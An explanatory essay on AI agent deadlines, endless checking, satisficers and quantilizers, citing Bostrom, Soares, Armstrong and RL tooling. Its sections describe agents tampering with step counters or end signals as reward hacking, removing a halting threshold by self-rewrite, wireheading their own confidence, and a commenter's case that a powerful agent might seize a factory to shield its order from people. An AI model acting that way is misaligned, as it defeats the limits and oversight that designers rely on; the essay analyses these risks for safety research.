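# Agents that cannot be sure their deadline has passed, and tampering with clocks and end signals

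## What does it mean to give an AI agent a deadline?

A deadline for an AI agent is the moment after which nothing the agent does should count toward its objective. Designers set deadlines because computing costs money and experiments have to finish, but a deadline can also serve safety. An agent that runs for one hour can do only what is possible in an hour. If its objective also ends with the hour, the agent gains nothing from a plan that produces results next year. A deadline should therefore limit both how long an agent acts and how far into the future its objective extends. One limit can hold without the other, and both depend on a device that keeps time.

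### Agents, utility and reward

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. A program that steers a simulated racing car is an agent, and so is a language model (a program that produces text) once other software lets it run code, open files or browse the web. Engineers call that software the harness. It gives the model tools, runs the model's actions and ends the run. In *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well agents keep to a requested working time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) count the model and its harness together as the agent. This is useful when studying time because a language model has no internal clock, as they point out, and can only infer the time from the text in front of it, much of which comes from the harness.

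Arguments about deadlines rely on expected utility theory, the standard account in philosophy and economics of how to choose under uncertainty. The theory gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is. An action's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome, and the theory recommends the action with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in the dry, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the theory recommends taking the umbrella. The same entry notes that the theory wrongly predicts what people choose in many situations. For AI agents, it serves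 mostly as an idealisation for working out what an objective would favour if a system pursued it competently.

In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, reward takes the place of utility. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and training pushes the agent toward actions that bring more of it in total. An episode is one run of such an agent, from its start to its end signal (the message, flag or command that ends a run). In the simplest case the agent's objective is the sum of the rewards over the episode,

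$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T,$$

where $T$ is the last step. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A task without an end needs the discount, because the sum could otherwise grow forever.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows how the $T$ in that sum affects behaviour. The sum leaves out everything after step $T$. The paper's smallest example has two states. In state A the agent can wait, for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every further step. If the episode has ten steps, an agent that jumps at step ten earns 1, while an agent that jumps at step seven earns 1 − 3 = −2. The best plan is to wait for nine steps and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty. An agent can learn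 this only if it knows how much time remains. Otherwise, its best option is to stay in A. In a less artificial test, a simulated hopping robot with the remaining time among its inputs learned to throw itself forward at the very end of its run, because this added distance and the fall came too late to affect its reward.

### Termination and truncation

That dive would be useless to anyone who wanted the robot to keep hopping. Whether the robot learns to dive depends on how the training software treats the last step.

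Gymnasium, an open-source library that connects learning programs to the simulated worlds in which they train, distinguishes two kinds of ending. Termination means the task itself ended, for example because the robot fell over or the agent reached its goal. Truncation means an outside limit, usually on time, cut off a task that could have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the agent should drive as fast as it can for exactly that number of laps, even if the car would crash a moment later. If the finish line is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it earns somewhat less reward in the laps that count but leaves the car in a safer state at the finish.

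Many learning algorithms estimate a state's value partly from their estimate of the next state's value, and this calculation differs between termination and truncation. Suppose the last action earned 1, the algorithm estimates the next state's value at 20, and the discount factor is 0.9. After a termination, there are no future rewards to count, so the algorithm records 1. After a truncation, it records 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, which includes an estimate of the rewards the agent could have collected if nobody had stopped it.

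For years, programmers confused the two kinds of ending, which older versions of the library reported with a single flag, `done`. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note by the library's maintainers, reports that in July 2022 only one of Google's top four tutorials for a popular algorithm handled the difference correctly. The maintainers split the flag in two. They rejected less disruptive fixes because old programs would have kept running with their errors uncorrected.

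According to the same note, a time limit counts as a termination if it is part of the task, and as a truncation if somebody adds it from outside, for instance to give the learner more varied practice. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* adds a practical test: the agent's observations have to include the remaining time if the limit is built in, whereas the agent gets no information about an outside limit.

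Only the built-in limit is a deadline in the full sense. Truncation stops the run from outside but leaves the objective open-ended. Pardo and colleagues trained their hopping robot in episodes of 200 steps and treated the cutoffs as truncations, and the robot afterwards kept hopping for at least a million steps. A designer who wants the safety benefit of a short horizon therefore has to put the deadline into the objective.

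Language-model harnesses have a rough counterpart to this. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the message that closes a run has a field for whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in a framework called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, Inspect's standard agent loop continues until the model submits an answer with a special tool, so the agent sends its own end signal. When it does so depends on its stopping rule, the condition under which an agent stops acting or checking. The counterpart is rough because a label on a finished run only records how the run ended and does not affect how far the model's objective reaches.

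### Where the deadline is kept

A deadline takes effect only through something physical, which is often as simple as a step counter, a stored number that rises by one each time the agent acts. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* contains little else. It sets the counter to zero when an episode starts, adds one after every action, and turns on the truncation flag once the counter reaches the maximum. Unless the simulated world has its own limit, only this check against the maximum truncates the episode.

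Operating systems keep several kinds of clock. The Linux manual page *clock_getres(2)* describes a time-of-day clock, which may jump because an administrator can set it by hand, and a "monotonic" clock, which counts from an arbitrary starting point and which nobody can set.

Some limits are set in tokens or dollars rather than time. Language models handle text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes how to give the company's model, Claude, a token allowance for a whole run. The allowance is advisory. Throughout the conversation, Anthropic's servers insert a marker showing how many tokens are left, so that the model can finish its work before they run out. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a firmer limit, set in dollars. When a session reaches that limit, the platform stops sending the model new requests but lets the current one finish.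 The session then goes idle, and it resumes if someone raises or removes the budget.

The timekeeper can also be a separate program. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each agent inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, with a supervising process outside it. The supervisor started a monotonic timer when it delivered the task and stopped the timer when the agent's session ended. The agent could look up the time but could not see or change the recorded runtime. Each run had two time limits. The instructions named a duration, which the agent was free to miss, and the supervisor enforced a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration the experimenters requested for that task.

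Finally, a person can stop the agent. Inspect, for example, has a pause command that holds an agent's call to its model.

The timers that enforce a deadline give different readings in normal use. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a busy server, a person's approval or the end of a pause. A run can last much longer than its working limit, so UK AISI advises setting both limits. Its example allows ten minutes of work, with a thirty-minute clock limit as a backstop. Docker, a company whose software packages and runs other programs, counts only working time in its agent budgets, because otherwise a budget would run out while the user was away. Docker keeps its counters in the computer's memory, so a restart resets them even when the stored conversation resumes where it left off.

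True time is the actual time, and recorded time is what the clock or step counter shows. Software has only recorded time, which drifts from true time through no one's fault when a server restarts or a machine stalls.

### Three ways to write the same deadline

In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) mentions an agent whose only goal is "to make 32 paperclips", and argues that even such a modest goal could keep an agent checking its work without end. Bostrom's agent had no deadline. With one, its goal might be to make 32 paperclips by 17:00.

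Suppose the agent starts at 16:00 and each action takes 3.6 seconds, so it can take 1,000 actions in an hour. The harness adds one to a step counter after every action and sends the end signal when the counter reaches 1,000. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, so the expected utility of a plan is the probability that it succeeds. For example, a plan with a 95% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The designer still has to define success, and can do so in three ways.

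| The deadline goes by | Utility is 1 if | What settles whether the deadline has passed |
|---|---|---|
| True time | 32 paperclips exist before 17:00 | The time it actually is |
| Recorded time | 32 paperclips exist before the counter reads 1,000 | A number in memory |
| Signal | 32 paperclips exist before the end signal arrives | The arrival of a message |

These objectives agree when the afternoon runs smoothly. Suppose instead that the wire-bending machine stalls for ten minutes at 16:30. The agent takes no actions during the stall, so the counter stops and reaches 1,000 only at 17:10. The 32nd paperclip is finished at 17:05. By true time the agent has failed, and its utility is 0. By recorded time it has succeeded, and its utility is 1. It has also succeeded by signal, because this harness sends the signal when the counter reaches 1,000. If a supervising process with its own accurate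 clock had sent the signal at 17:00, the agent would have failed by signal. The objectives can therefore assign different utilities to the same tray of paperclips even when nobody has interfered with anything.

Someone who asks for paperclips by 17:00 presumably means 17:00 in true time. The reinforcement-learning agents described above follow a counter and an end signal, because their rewards add up until that signal changes. An agent may therefore learn to work to a different deadline from the one the designer intended, and nobody will notice as long as the clocks agree.

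### How a deadline can fail

The agent may never be certain that the deadline has passed or that its task is done, so it may keep acting or checking after its designers expected it to stop. It may also gain by changing when the task ends. Tampering means changing a clock, counter or end signal in a way the designers did not intend. If the agent holds its step counter at 999 until the 32nd paperclip is ready at 17:05, it has tampered. It has also engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, because it received a score of 1 even though the paperclips were late.

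If an agent's deadline is set by true time, the agent may doubt that it has passed, because it has only records of the time to go by. If the deadline is set by recorded time, the agent might tamper with the clock or counter. If a signal marks the deadline, the agent might delay or block the message, or send it early.

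## Why might an agent that has finished its task keep checking, and what would stop it?

Bostrom imagined an agent that maximises expected utility and has already made the 32 paperclips its task required. One of them may still be bent, so the agent can use spare resources to test whether all 32 meet the specification and correct any that do not. It can then repeat the tests in case it missed something. Each batch of tests adds less than the one before, but Bostrom argued that the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility and acquiring the resources had no relevant downside for the agent.

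Bostrom's example supports his larger claim that agents with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources. An agent told to make as many paperclips as possible can use more wire. Bostrom argued that even an agent with a target of 32 paperclips might have reasons to acquire more resources.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that testing might never settle whether the agent had made the paperclips, because it could have hallucinated them or have false memories of making them. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, an agent whose only goal is ten paperclips would always rather become more certain that there are ten than do nothing.

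In a talk at Google, published in 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the same problem with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Soares supposed that Mickey had programmed the broom with a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This function gives no credit for extra water. But if the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise that probability slightly, because the cauldron could have a leak or "full" could mean a little above the brim.

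Soares found two faults in the program. It leaves out most of what Mickey cares about, and it makes the broom push the probability of success as high as it can. His fuller version of Mickey's preferences gives a flooded workshop a utility of −10. With that term, more water could add at most 0.001 to expected utility, so the broom would stop adding water once another bucket raised the chance of a flood by more than one in 10,000. It might still measure the water level all night, because measuring can't cause a flood and the broom would still be trying to make success more certain.

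### Why certainty never arrives

Both examples need the probability of success to stay below 1. A Bayesian agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. If $S$ means that the order is sound, $F$ that it has a flaw, and $E$ is the evidence, the rule is

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}.$$

An agent that starts with any doubt has $P(F) > 0$. The fraction then equals 1 only if $P(E \mid F) = 0$, which means that a flawed order could not have produced the evidence. No ordinary test meets that standard. A gauge can stick, a camera can miss a bend, and even the memory of a perfect inspection could be one of Bostrom's false memories. One commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, stated the general result that a finite amount of evidence cannot move a Bayesian from a probability between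 0 and 1 to exactly 0 or 1. Another pointed out that the problem extends to pure calculation, since an agent told to work out pi to ten decimal places can doubt its own arithmetic.

Suppose a finished order has a 1% chance of a flaw, and a check finds 90% of flaws and never rejects a sound order. The odds that the order is sound start at 99 to 1. Each pass multiplies them by ten, because a flawed order is a tenth as likely to pass as a sound one. The odds rise to 990 to 1 after one pass and 9,900 to 1 after two, but no number of passes makes it certain that the order is sound.

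On a real computer, rounding might stop the checks. The usual 64-bit number format keeps about sixteen significant digits, so after fifteen passes in a row the stored probability of success rounds to exactly 1. A designer could hardly rely on this, because an agent that stored the probability of a flaw instead could continue past 300 checks before that number rounded to zero. Even an agent whose stored probability of success had reached exactly 1 would only be indifferent between stopping and checking again.

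### What another check is worth

Doubt alone gives an agent no reason to check. In another footnote, Bostrom gives the standard definition of the value of information: the expected value of the best decisions an agent can make with the information, minus that of the best decisions it can make without it. Information that will never change a decision is therefore worth nothing. If the paperclips have left the factory and the agent cannot recall or replace them, checking cannot improve them. The agent in the argument keeps testing because it can still correct any faults it finds.

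In this version, each check repairs the flaws it finds. Success still has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The order starts with a 0.01 chance of a flaw, and the first check removes 90% of that chance, which adds 0.009 to expected utility. The second removes 90% of the remaining 0.001 and adds 0.0009. The third adds 0.00009. If checking has no downside, the agent always has a reason to run one more check, although all the checks after the first can together add no more than 0.001.

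Now suppose each check lowers the agent's utility by 0.0005. The first check brings a net gain of 0.0085 and the second a net gain of 0.0004. A third would add 0.00009 and subtract 0.0005, so the agent stops after two. Its total utility is 0.9999 − 0.001 = 0.9989, compared with 0.9985 after one check and 0.99849 after three.

Much smaller charges also work.

| Cost of one check | Checks before stopping | Chance of a flaw that remains |
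|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0005 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One millionth | 4 | 1 in a million |
| One millionth of a millionth | 10 | 1 in a million million |
| 0 | No limit | Approaches zero |

From the third row to the fourth, the cost of each check falls by a factor of a million, but the agent makes only six more checks. So with any fixed cost above zero, the agent soon stops checking.

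In the table, every check has a fresh chance of catching whatever the last one missed, but real checks often miss the same errors. If the gauge misreads a certain kind of bend, it will misread it every time, so the agent gains more from building a different instrument than from using the old one again. A commenter on the termination puzzle thought that after a few photographs, the main remaining doubt would be whether these were the paperclips the user had in mind, and that any half-decent machine would ask. Someone replied that it would ask and then look for something else to do, because some further step could always raise its confidence a little. A small doubt might lead to a large project this way, since inventing ever better tests could take far more resources than repeating a simple one.

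### Putting a price on effort

Every real check uses time and energy, but this lowers the agent's utility only if its utility function counts them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent whose utility function does not. The agent acts in a universe divided into regions and can spend resources in each. Its utility depends only on the final state of the regions, so it loses nothing by working harder or longer. The paper proves that if a region does not matter to the agent, and some plan there yields new resources while using up none, then adding that plan never lowers the agent's utility. If the extra resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere, the agent will take them unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

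The model supports only part of Bostrom's argument. It shows why an agent would take free resources, but not why it would use them to keep checking forever. For that, the agent must also be uncertain about the results of its actions. In the model, every action has a known result, so the agent has nothing to check, and every plan must end with a command to halt.

The obvious remedy is to include a penalty for effort in the objective. One commenter on the termination puzzle proposed the goal "make 32 paperclips, and halt as quickly as possible". That agent would stop checking once the value of halting outweighed its remaining doubt. Another commenter wanted a penalty on resource use that also covered any agents the machine built to act for it. Otherwise, the machine could avoid the penalty by having a helper do the checking.

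A penalty for checking can also fail if it shrinks too fast. Bostrom expected the cost of acquiring resources to keep falling as technology matured, until the one-off cost of launching a single self-reproducing space probe could open up much of the observable universe. He concluded that an agent might go on acquiring resources indefinitely even if the benefits shrank steeply. In the paperclip order, suppose the first check carries a penalty of 0.0005 and each later penalty is a twentieth of the one before, because the agent keeps improving its equipment. The gain from each check is a tenth of the last. The second check then gains 0.0009 for a penalty of 0.000025, and the third gains 0.00009 for a penalty of 0.00000125. Because the penalty falls faster than the gain, the agent never stops, and its penalties add up to less than 0.00053. A minimum penalty of 0.000001 per check would end the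 series after four, so the design needs a minimum that holds whatever the agent does to its equipment.

Under a third proposal from the same discussion, the agent instead has a fixed amount of resources and must make 32 paperclips with the highest confidence it can reach using only those resources. This limits how much the agent can check, but it doesn't discourage checking. If the resources are enough for fifty checks, the agent has a reason to run all fifty, because the objective doesn't reward it for leaving resources unused.

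Other work can stop an agent from checking even without a penalty on actions. Suppose a new order is waiting that would take 400 actions and add 0.95 to expected utility, an average of about 0.0024 per action. If a check takes one action, the first check on the old order adds more than that and the second adds less, so the agent checks once and moves on. People mostly behave this way because they have many aims, and recounting paperclips would take time away from the others.

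However, an agent may run out of other work, or it may have enough machines to fill the new order and recheck the old one at the same time. Giving it more goals does not help if it can complete each one, because it will then have a small doubt about whether it really completed each.

### Would seizing resources put the paperclips at risk?

Even if checks used no resources and the agent had nothing else to do, it might not take over a factory to build a finer gauge, because people may object. After five checks, the chance of a flaw is one in ten million. If seizing the factory carried a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody would scrap the order in response, that risk would be ten thousand times the most the agent could gain. An agent with an order to fill every year would have still more to lose, since a fight this year could prevent it from making next year's paperclips.

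A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* described how the comparison could instead favor a takeover. People around the agent might interfere with it in any case. If the chance that one of them spoils the order is 0.002 and the chance that a takeover fails is 0.001, taking over is safer. The commenter granted that the probabilities might be different, but thought a takeover was more likely to be the safer choice the more powerful the AI was at the start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached a similar result in their model, where agents trade and cooperate only while this gets them more than force would.

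In this reply, the agent now seizes power to protect the order from people, and its doubt about whether it has made 32 good paperclips plays almost no part. An agent that was certain of its count would have the same motive for as long as the paperclips had to survive. Together, the objection and the reply narrow the original argument. Doubt about a finished task gives a weak agent no good reason to provoke anybody, and it gives a strong agent a much smaller reason than fear of interference does. Doubt can still lead an agent to keep running checks that nobody would notice or mind, such as checks on idle computers. Bostrom allowed that agents might not find it worthwhile to accumulate resources if they lacked easy ways to do so, or if they faced competitors of similar power.

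### Stopping at a threshold

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises an apparent difficulty with telling an agent to stop once it is sure enough. If the goal is to "achieve the task with probability $p$", for some $p$ below 1, the agent can never be fully certain that its probability has reached $p$. It would therefore seem to need to check its own confidence, then check that check, and so on without end.

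The post's answer is that the agent only has to be $p$-certain, not to know that it is. The program compares a stored number with a threshold and halts when the number is large enough, whether or not the agent has any view about its own state of mind. With a threshold of 99.95%, the paperclip agent stops after two clean checks, when the odds reach 9,900 to 1. A commenter compared the supposed regress to the idea that seeing requires a little man inside the head to look at the picture.

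Statisticians have used rules of this kind since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test. An inspector using the test to decide whether a batch is sound or faulty updates a ratio after each observation. The ratio measures how much better the results so far are predicted by the hypothesis that the batch is sound than by the hypothesis that it is faulty. If the ratio rises above an upper limit, the inspector accepts that the batch is sound. If it falls below a lower limit, the inspector accepts that the batch is faulty. Otherwise, the inspector takes another observation. The limits depend on how often the inspector is willing to make each kind of mistake, so the inspector can stop without being certain.

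Wald's problem belongs to the theory of optimal stopping, which deals with when another observation is no longer worth making. Applied to the paperclip order, the theory shows that a penalty for each check can have the same effect as a rule to stop at a set level of confidence. The expected benefit of the next check is 0.9 times the current chance of a flaw. If each check carries a penalty of 0.0005, another check is worthwhile only while that chance is above 0.00056. An agent that maximises expected utility under this penalty will therefore stop as soon as it is about 99.94% sure there is no flaw, without any separate instruction to do so.

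When each check carries a penalty in the agent's objective, stopping at the threshold that follows from the penalty is the best the agent can do by that objective. When checks carry no penalty and a programmer adds a threshold, the agent would do better by its objective without it. One commenter on the puzzle argued that a line of code that halts the program above $p$ would work in an agent that could not rewrite itself and did not know the line existed. An agent that knew of the line but could not remove it might try to work around it, as people work around their own known weaknesses. An agent that could rewrite itself would probably remove the line.

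The programmer could move the threshold into the utility function, so that the agent gets a utility of 1 for being at least $p$-certain. The same commenter objected that the agent would then care about its own beliefs, which it may be able to change without affecting the paperclips, for example by avoiding bad news or editing its stored confidence level. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals could stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. An agent that values paperclips has a reason to keep its beliefs accurate, but it can lose that reason if it values confidence instead.

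### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon held that people satisfice, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough rather than look for the best one. Building an agent that satisfices would seem to be a natural way to prevent endless checking. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, its expected number is nine and it is satisfied.

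Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer might not remain one. For any utility function, a maximiser produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, which will sometimes pass over the better choice. A satisficer that can modify itself may therefore turn itself into a maximiser to reach its target, if doing so is simpler than carrying out its original plan. Armstrong concluded that designers should treat satisficers as no less dangerous than maximisers, unless they could reliably forbid every form of this self-modification.

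A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected number before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected number to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she becomes one. Other commenters noted that Sally would not have to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy at the start and keep to it, though she would still behave as a maximiser.

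Several of them disputed the definition of a satisficer. Armstrong's agent wants its expected number of paperclips to reach nine. It would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, although it would almost certainly end up with none. Someone satisfied with nine paperclips more likely means that the first nine count and any more add nothing. An agent with that preference would turn down the gamble and see no difference between Sally's nine and her ten. But it is an expected-utility maximiser with a ceiling on its utility, and Armstrong had already noted that such an agent would count its paperclips obsessively. The ceiling removes its reason to make extra paperclips, but not its reason to recheck the ones it has.

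An agent that has made 32 paperclips may also have a reason to make spares. If each paperclip has a 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that all 32 are good is about 72%. If the goal is at least 32 good paperclips, one spare raises the probability of success to about 96%, and a second raises it to more than 99%. If the goal is exactly 32, the agent can't make spares, so it goes back to checking.

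Armstrong's own version avoids the endless checking, since an agent that is content at 90% has no reason to run another test. Armstrong shows that becoming a maximiser is one of the actions that would satisfy the agent, and in Sally's case the only one. In other cases many actions may pass the threshold, some harmless and some not, and the definition does not determine which the agent will take. His conclusion that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers therefore needs a further assumption about how they search for a satisfactory plan. Armstrong also rejected requiring that expected utility never fall back below the threshold, because the agent could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off so that no bad news could reach it.

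### Quantilizers and other mild optimisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different way to limit how hard an agent tries. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her design, the quantilizer, using the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. This distribution could describe what human inspectors would do with a finished order. According to *when to use quantilization*, a later LessWrong post, a $q$-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

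The random choice limits the probability of a harmful action. If $q$ is 0.1, the agent discards the worst nine-tenths of the distribution and multiplies the remaining probabilities by ten, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the inspectors. If one inspector in a million would seize a neighbouring factory to test paperclips, the quantilizer does so with a probability of at most one in 100,000. At $q = 0.01$ the limit is one in 10,000. The same bound applies to building a maximiser to do the checking, a plan that a satisficer could find acceptable.

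Whether a quantilizer stops checking depends on whether it chooses one action at a time or a complete plan. Suppose that inspectors who have just finished a check run another 10% of the time and otherwise go home, and that checking has no drawbacks, so another check always has the higher expected utility. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that chooses afresh after each check never stops, because the only action in its top tenth is to check again. If it instead picks a complete plan at the start, its top tenth consists of all the plans with at least one further check, in the proportions in which inspectors follow them. Nine in ten of those plans contain exactly one further check, and the average is about 1.1. The guarantee weakens with every separate decision, since two choices in a row can make a sequence of actions a hundred times as likely as it was among people, and three can make it a thousand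 times as likely.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution, so harmful actions that people often take will remain common. Caution also limits performance. Picking from the top tenth is equivalent to making about 3.3 binary choices, so a quantilizer will not find plans much better than the good ones people already use. That doesn't matter for rechecking 32 paperclips, but it would for a task that people cannot do.

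Soares describes the wider aim as getting a system to "not try too hard", and researchers call work on it mild optimisation. *Task (AI goal)* sets out what such work would have to achieve. It appears on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia for which MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote much of the material on AI. It defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible clearly does not meet this definition. Filling the cauldron fails less obviously, because the goal concerns a single vessel in a single room, yet more effort always slightly raises the probability that it is full. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds a condition that the broom violates: a finished task must not become more and more preferable as the agent puts more effort into it.

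This definition does not say how to build an agent that meets it. An order for 32 paperclips by 17:00 has limits in space and time, but it is not a task in this sense until something makes the agent indifferent between a 0.9999 and a 0.99999 chance of success, or penalises pursuing the gain by more than it is worth. Arbital's *Limited AGI* applies this requirement to every level of a system's internal organisation. The reason, which Soares gave, is that a system with a modest overall goal may contain an open-ended optimiser, such as a component that keeps trying to improve the system's use of memory. A penalty attached to the top-level goal would not restrain that component.

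### Which premises carry the argument?

Most of this debate has focused on certainty. The premise that the agent never becomes certain is hard to dispute, but it is also nearly harmless. The paperclip agent that loses 0.0005 per check is no more certain than the one that loses nothing, yet it stops after two checks. The argument that an agent will keep checking depends on three other conditions: the agent can still repair what it finds, it maximises expected utility, and it gains more from another check than it loses by making it, however small the gain becomes. The last condition includes having nothing better to do, since checking can take time from other work.

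Of these, the lack of a penalty for further checking is the easiest for a designer to fix, and an agent given such a penalty has no reason to remove it. Thresholds and satisficing are instead meant to change the agent's maximising, but they can fail when the agent can rewrite itself or build another agent. A penalty has to apply to everything the agent sets in motion and must not shrink toward zero, and nobody has shown how to guarantee this for an agent that can find resources its designers did not think to count. The problem looks manageable for an ordinary program whose actions all pass through one metered account. The argument also describes an idealised maximiser, so experiments are needed to find out how much today's language-model agents check their work.

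A deadline seems to rule out the remaining premise, that mistakes can still be repaired. If only paperclips made before 17:00 count, no correction after 17:00 can help, and an agent that knows 17:00 has passed gains nothing from checking.

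## What does an agent do if it cannot be sure the deadline has passed?

A deadline therefore looks like a simple way to prevent endless checking. A request for 32 paperclips "as soon as possible" doesn't prevent it, because it sets no time after which a correction is too late. The agent could make the paperclips quickly and then check them for years.

This argument is right about the goal, but it assumes that the agent knows the time. If the goal refers to true time, the agent has to act on the probability it assigns to 17:00 not having passed yet. A clock that reads 17:10 makes that probability small but not zero.

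### What a small doubt is worth

Let $q$ be the agent's probability that the deadline is still ahead. Let $g$ be the amount an action would add to utility if it came in time, and let $c$ be the action's cost in the same units. If the deadline has passed, the action adds nothing but still costs $c$. Its expected net gain is

$$q \times g + (1 - q) \times 0 - c = qg - c,$$

so the agent should go on if $qg$ is greater than $c$. This rule is an original derivation from expected utility theory and does not come from a published source.

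Suppose the clock reads 17:10 and the agent sees a 1 in 10,000 chance ($q = 0.0001$) that the true time is before the 17:00 deadline. It has already checked its paperclips once, and a second check would add 0.0009 to expected utility if it came in time. The expected gain is now 0.0001 × 0.0009 = 0.00000009, one ten-thousandth of what it was before the deadline. The agent would then have run this check even if the effort lowered expected utility by 0.0005. Now a loss of 0.0000001 is enough to stop it. If checking involves no loss at all, the agent still checks, because the expected gain is above zero.

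An agent that has missed its deadline has a stronger reason to continue than one that has met it. If only 31 paperclips are ready at 17:10 and finishing the last would give a 95% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.000095, about a thousand times the value of the second check. But when utility runs from 0 to 1, no action can add more than 1, so doubt about the deadline can't make an action worth more than $q$, which is 0.0001 here, and any larger penalty for acting would stop this agent.

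If the objective has no ceiling, the expected gain from continuing has no such limit. Suppose each paperclip made before 17:00 adds 1 to utility and the factory could make another 1,000. With the same 0.0001 chance that the deadline has not passed, the expected gain is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, and the agent would keep the factory running if doing so reduced utility by less than that. If the factory could make a million, the expected gain would be 100. A deadline is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on the goal itself, because a large enough potential gain can make continuing worthwhile even when there is only a tiny chance that time remains.

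The rule also assumes that costs still count after the deadline. A designer who writes that nothing after 17:00 counts may exempt the costs by accident. The expected net gain then becomes $q(g - c)$, which is positive whenever $g$ exceeds $c$, however small $q$ is. With $c$ at 0.0005, the agent would run its second check at 17:10 and decline a third, just as it would have at 16:50, so the deadline would not affect when it stopped. To avoid this, the designer has to keep counting the cost of effort after the deadline.

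### How an agent could be wrong about the time

If the deadline is still ahead when the clock reads 17:10, the clock must be more than ten minutes fast. Drift is an unlikely cause, since a computer's clock usually gains or loses at most a few seconds a day. But an administrator could have set the clock forward by mistake, or somebody could have forged the reading to make the agent stop early. A step counter runs fast when the steps take less time than the designer expected. In the paperclip example, 1,000 actions at three seconds each take only fifty minutes, so the counter reaches 1,000 at 16:50.

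Other faults, such as a pause or a stalled machine, make the recorded time fall behind the actual time, and the agent may then work past its deadline without suspecting it. If the harness saves the agent's state at 16:30 and restores it at 18:00, the agent's latest record of the time is ninety minutes old. Several copies restored from the same saved state will all have this record, and none can tell from it whether another copy has already finished the order. In a long run, an agent may also lose the starting time, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text and the harness may drop the oldest messages to make room.

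The agent's whole environment might also be a simulation with its own clock, perhaps built to test what the agent does after a deadline. The simulated clock could read 17:10 when the true time is 15:00. But an agent that values real paperclips gains nothing by bending simulated wire, so this possibility may add less to $q$ than it seems to. In the rule above, $q$ has to be the probability both that the deadline is ahead and that the action can still affect the result.

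Some of these doubts fade as the agent waits. Once its clock reads 20:00, the deadline has passed even if the clock is almost three hours fast. The agent still can't rule out that somebody set the clock to the wrong day.

### Adding more clocks

An agent can also reduce its doubt by checking a second clock. Suppose it starts out thinking the deadline is equally likely to be ahead or past. Each clock has a 1% chance of reading 17:10 if the deadline is still ahead and, for simplicity, always reads 17:10 if the deadline has passed. By Bayes' rule, each clock that reads 17:10 multiplies the odds that the deadline is ahead by 0.01. The odds are 1 to 100 after one clock and 1 to 10,000 after two, which is roughly the doubt in the example above.

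This calculation requires the clocks to go wrong independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that all of them copy one faulty source, which makes them read 17:10 whatever the true time. If the deadline is still ahead, the probability that all $n$ clocks read 17:10 is

$$L_n = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01^n,$$

and the agent's remaining doubt is $q = L_n / (L_n + 1)$. More clocks shrink the second term of $L_n$ but leave the first as it was.

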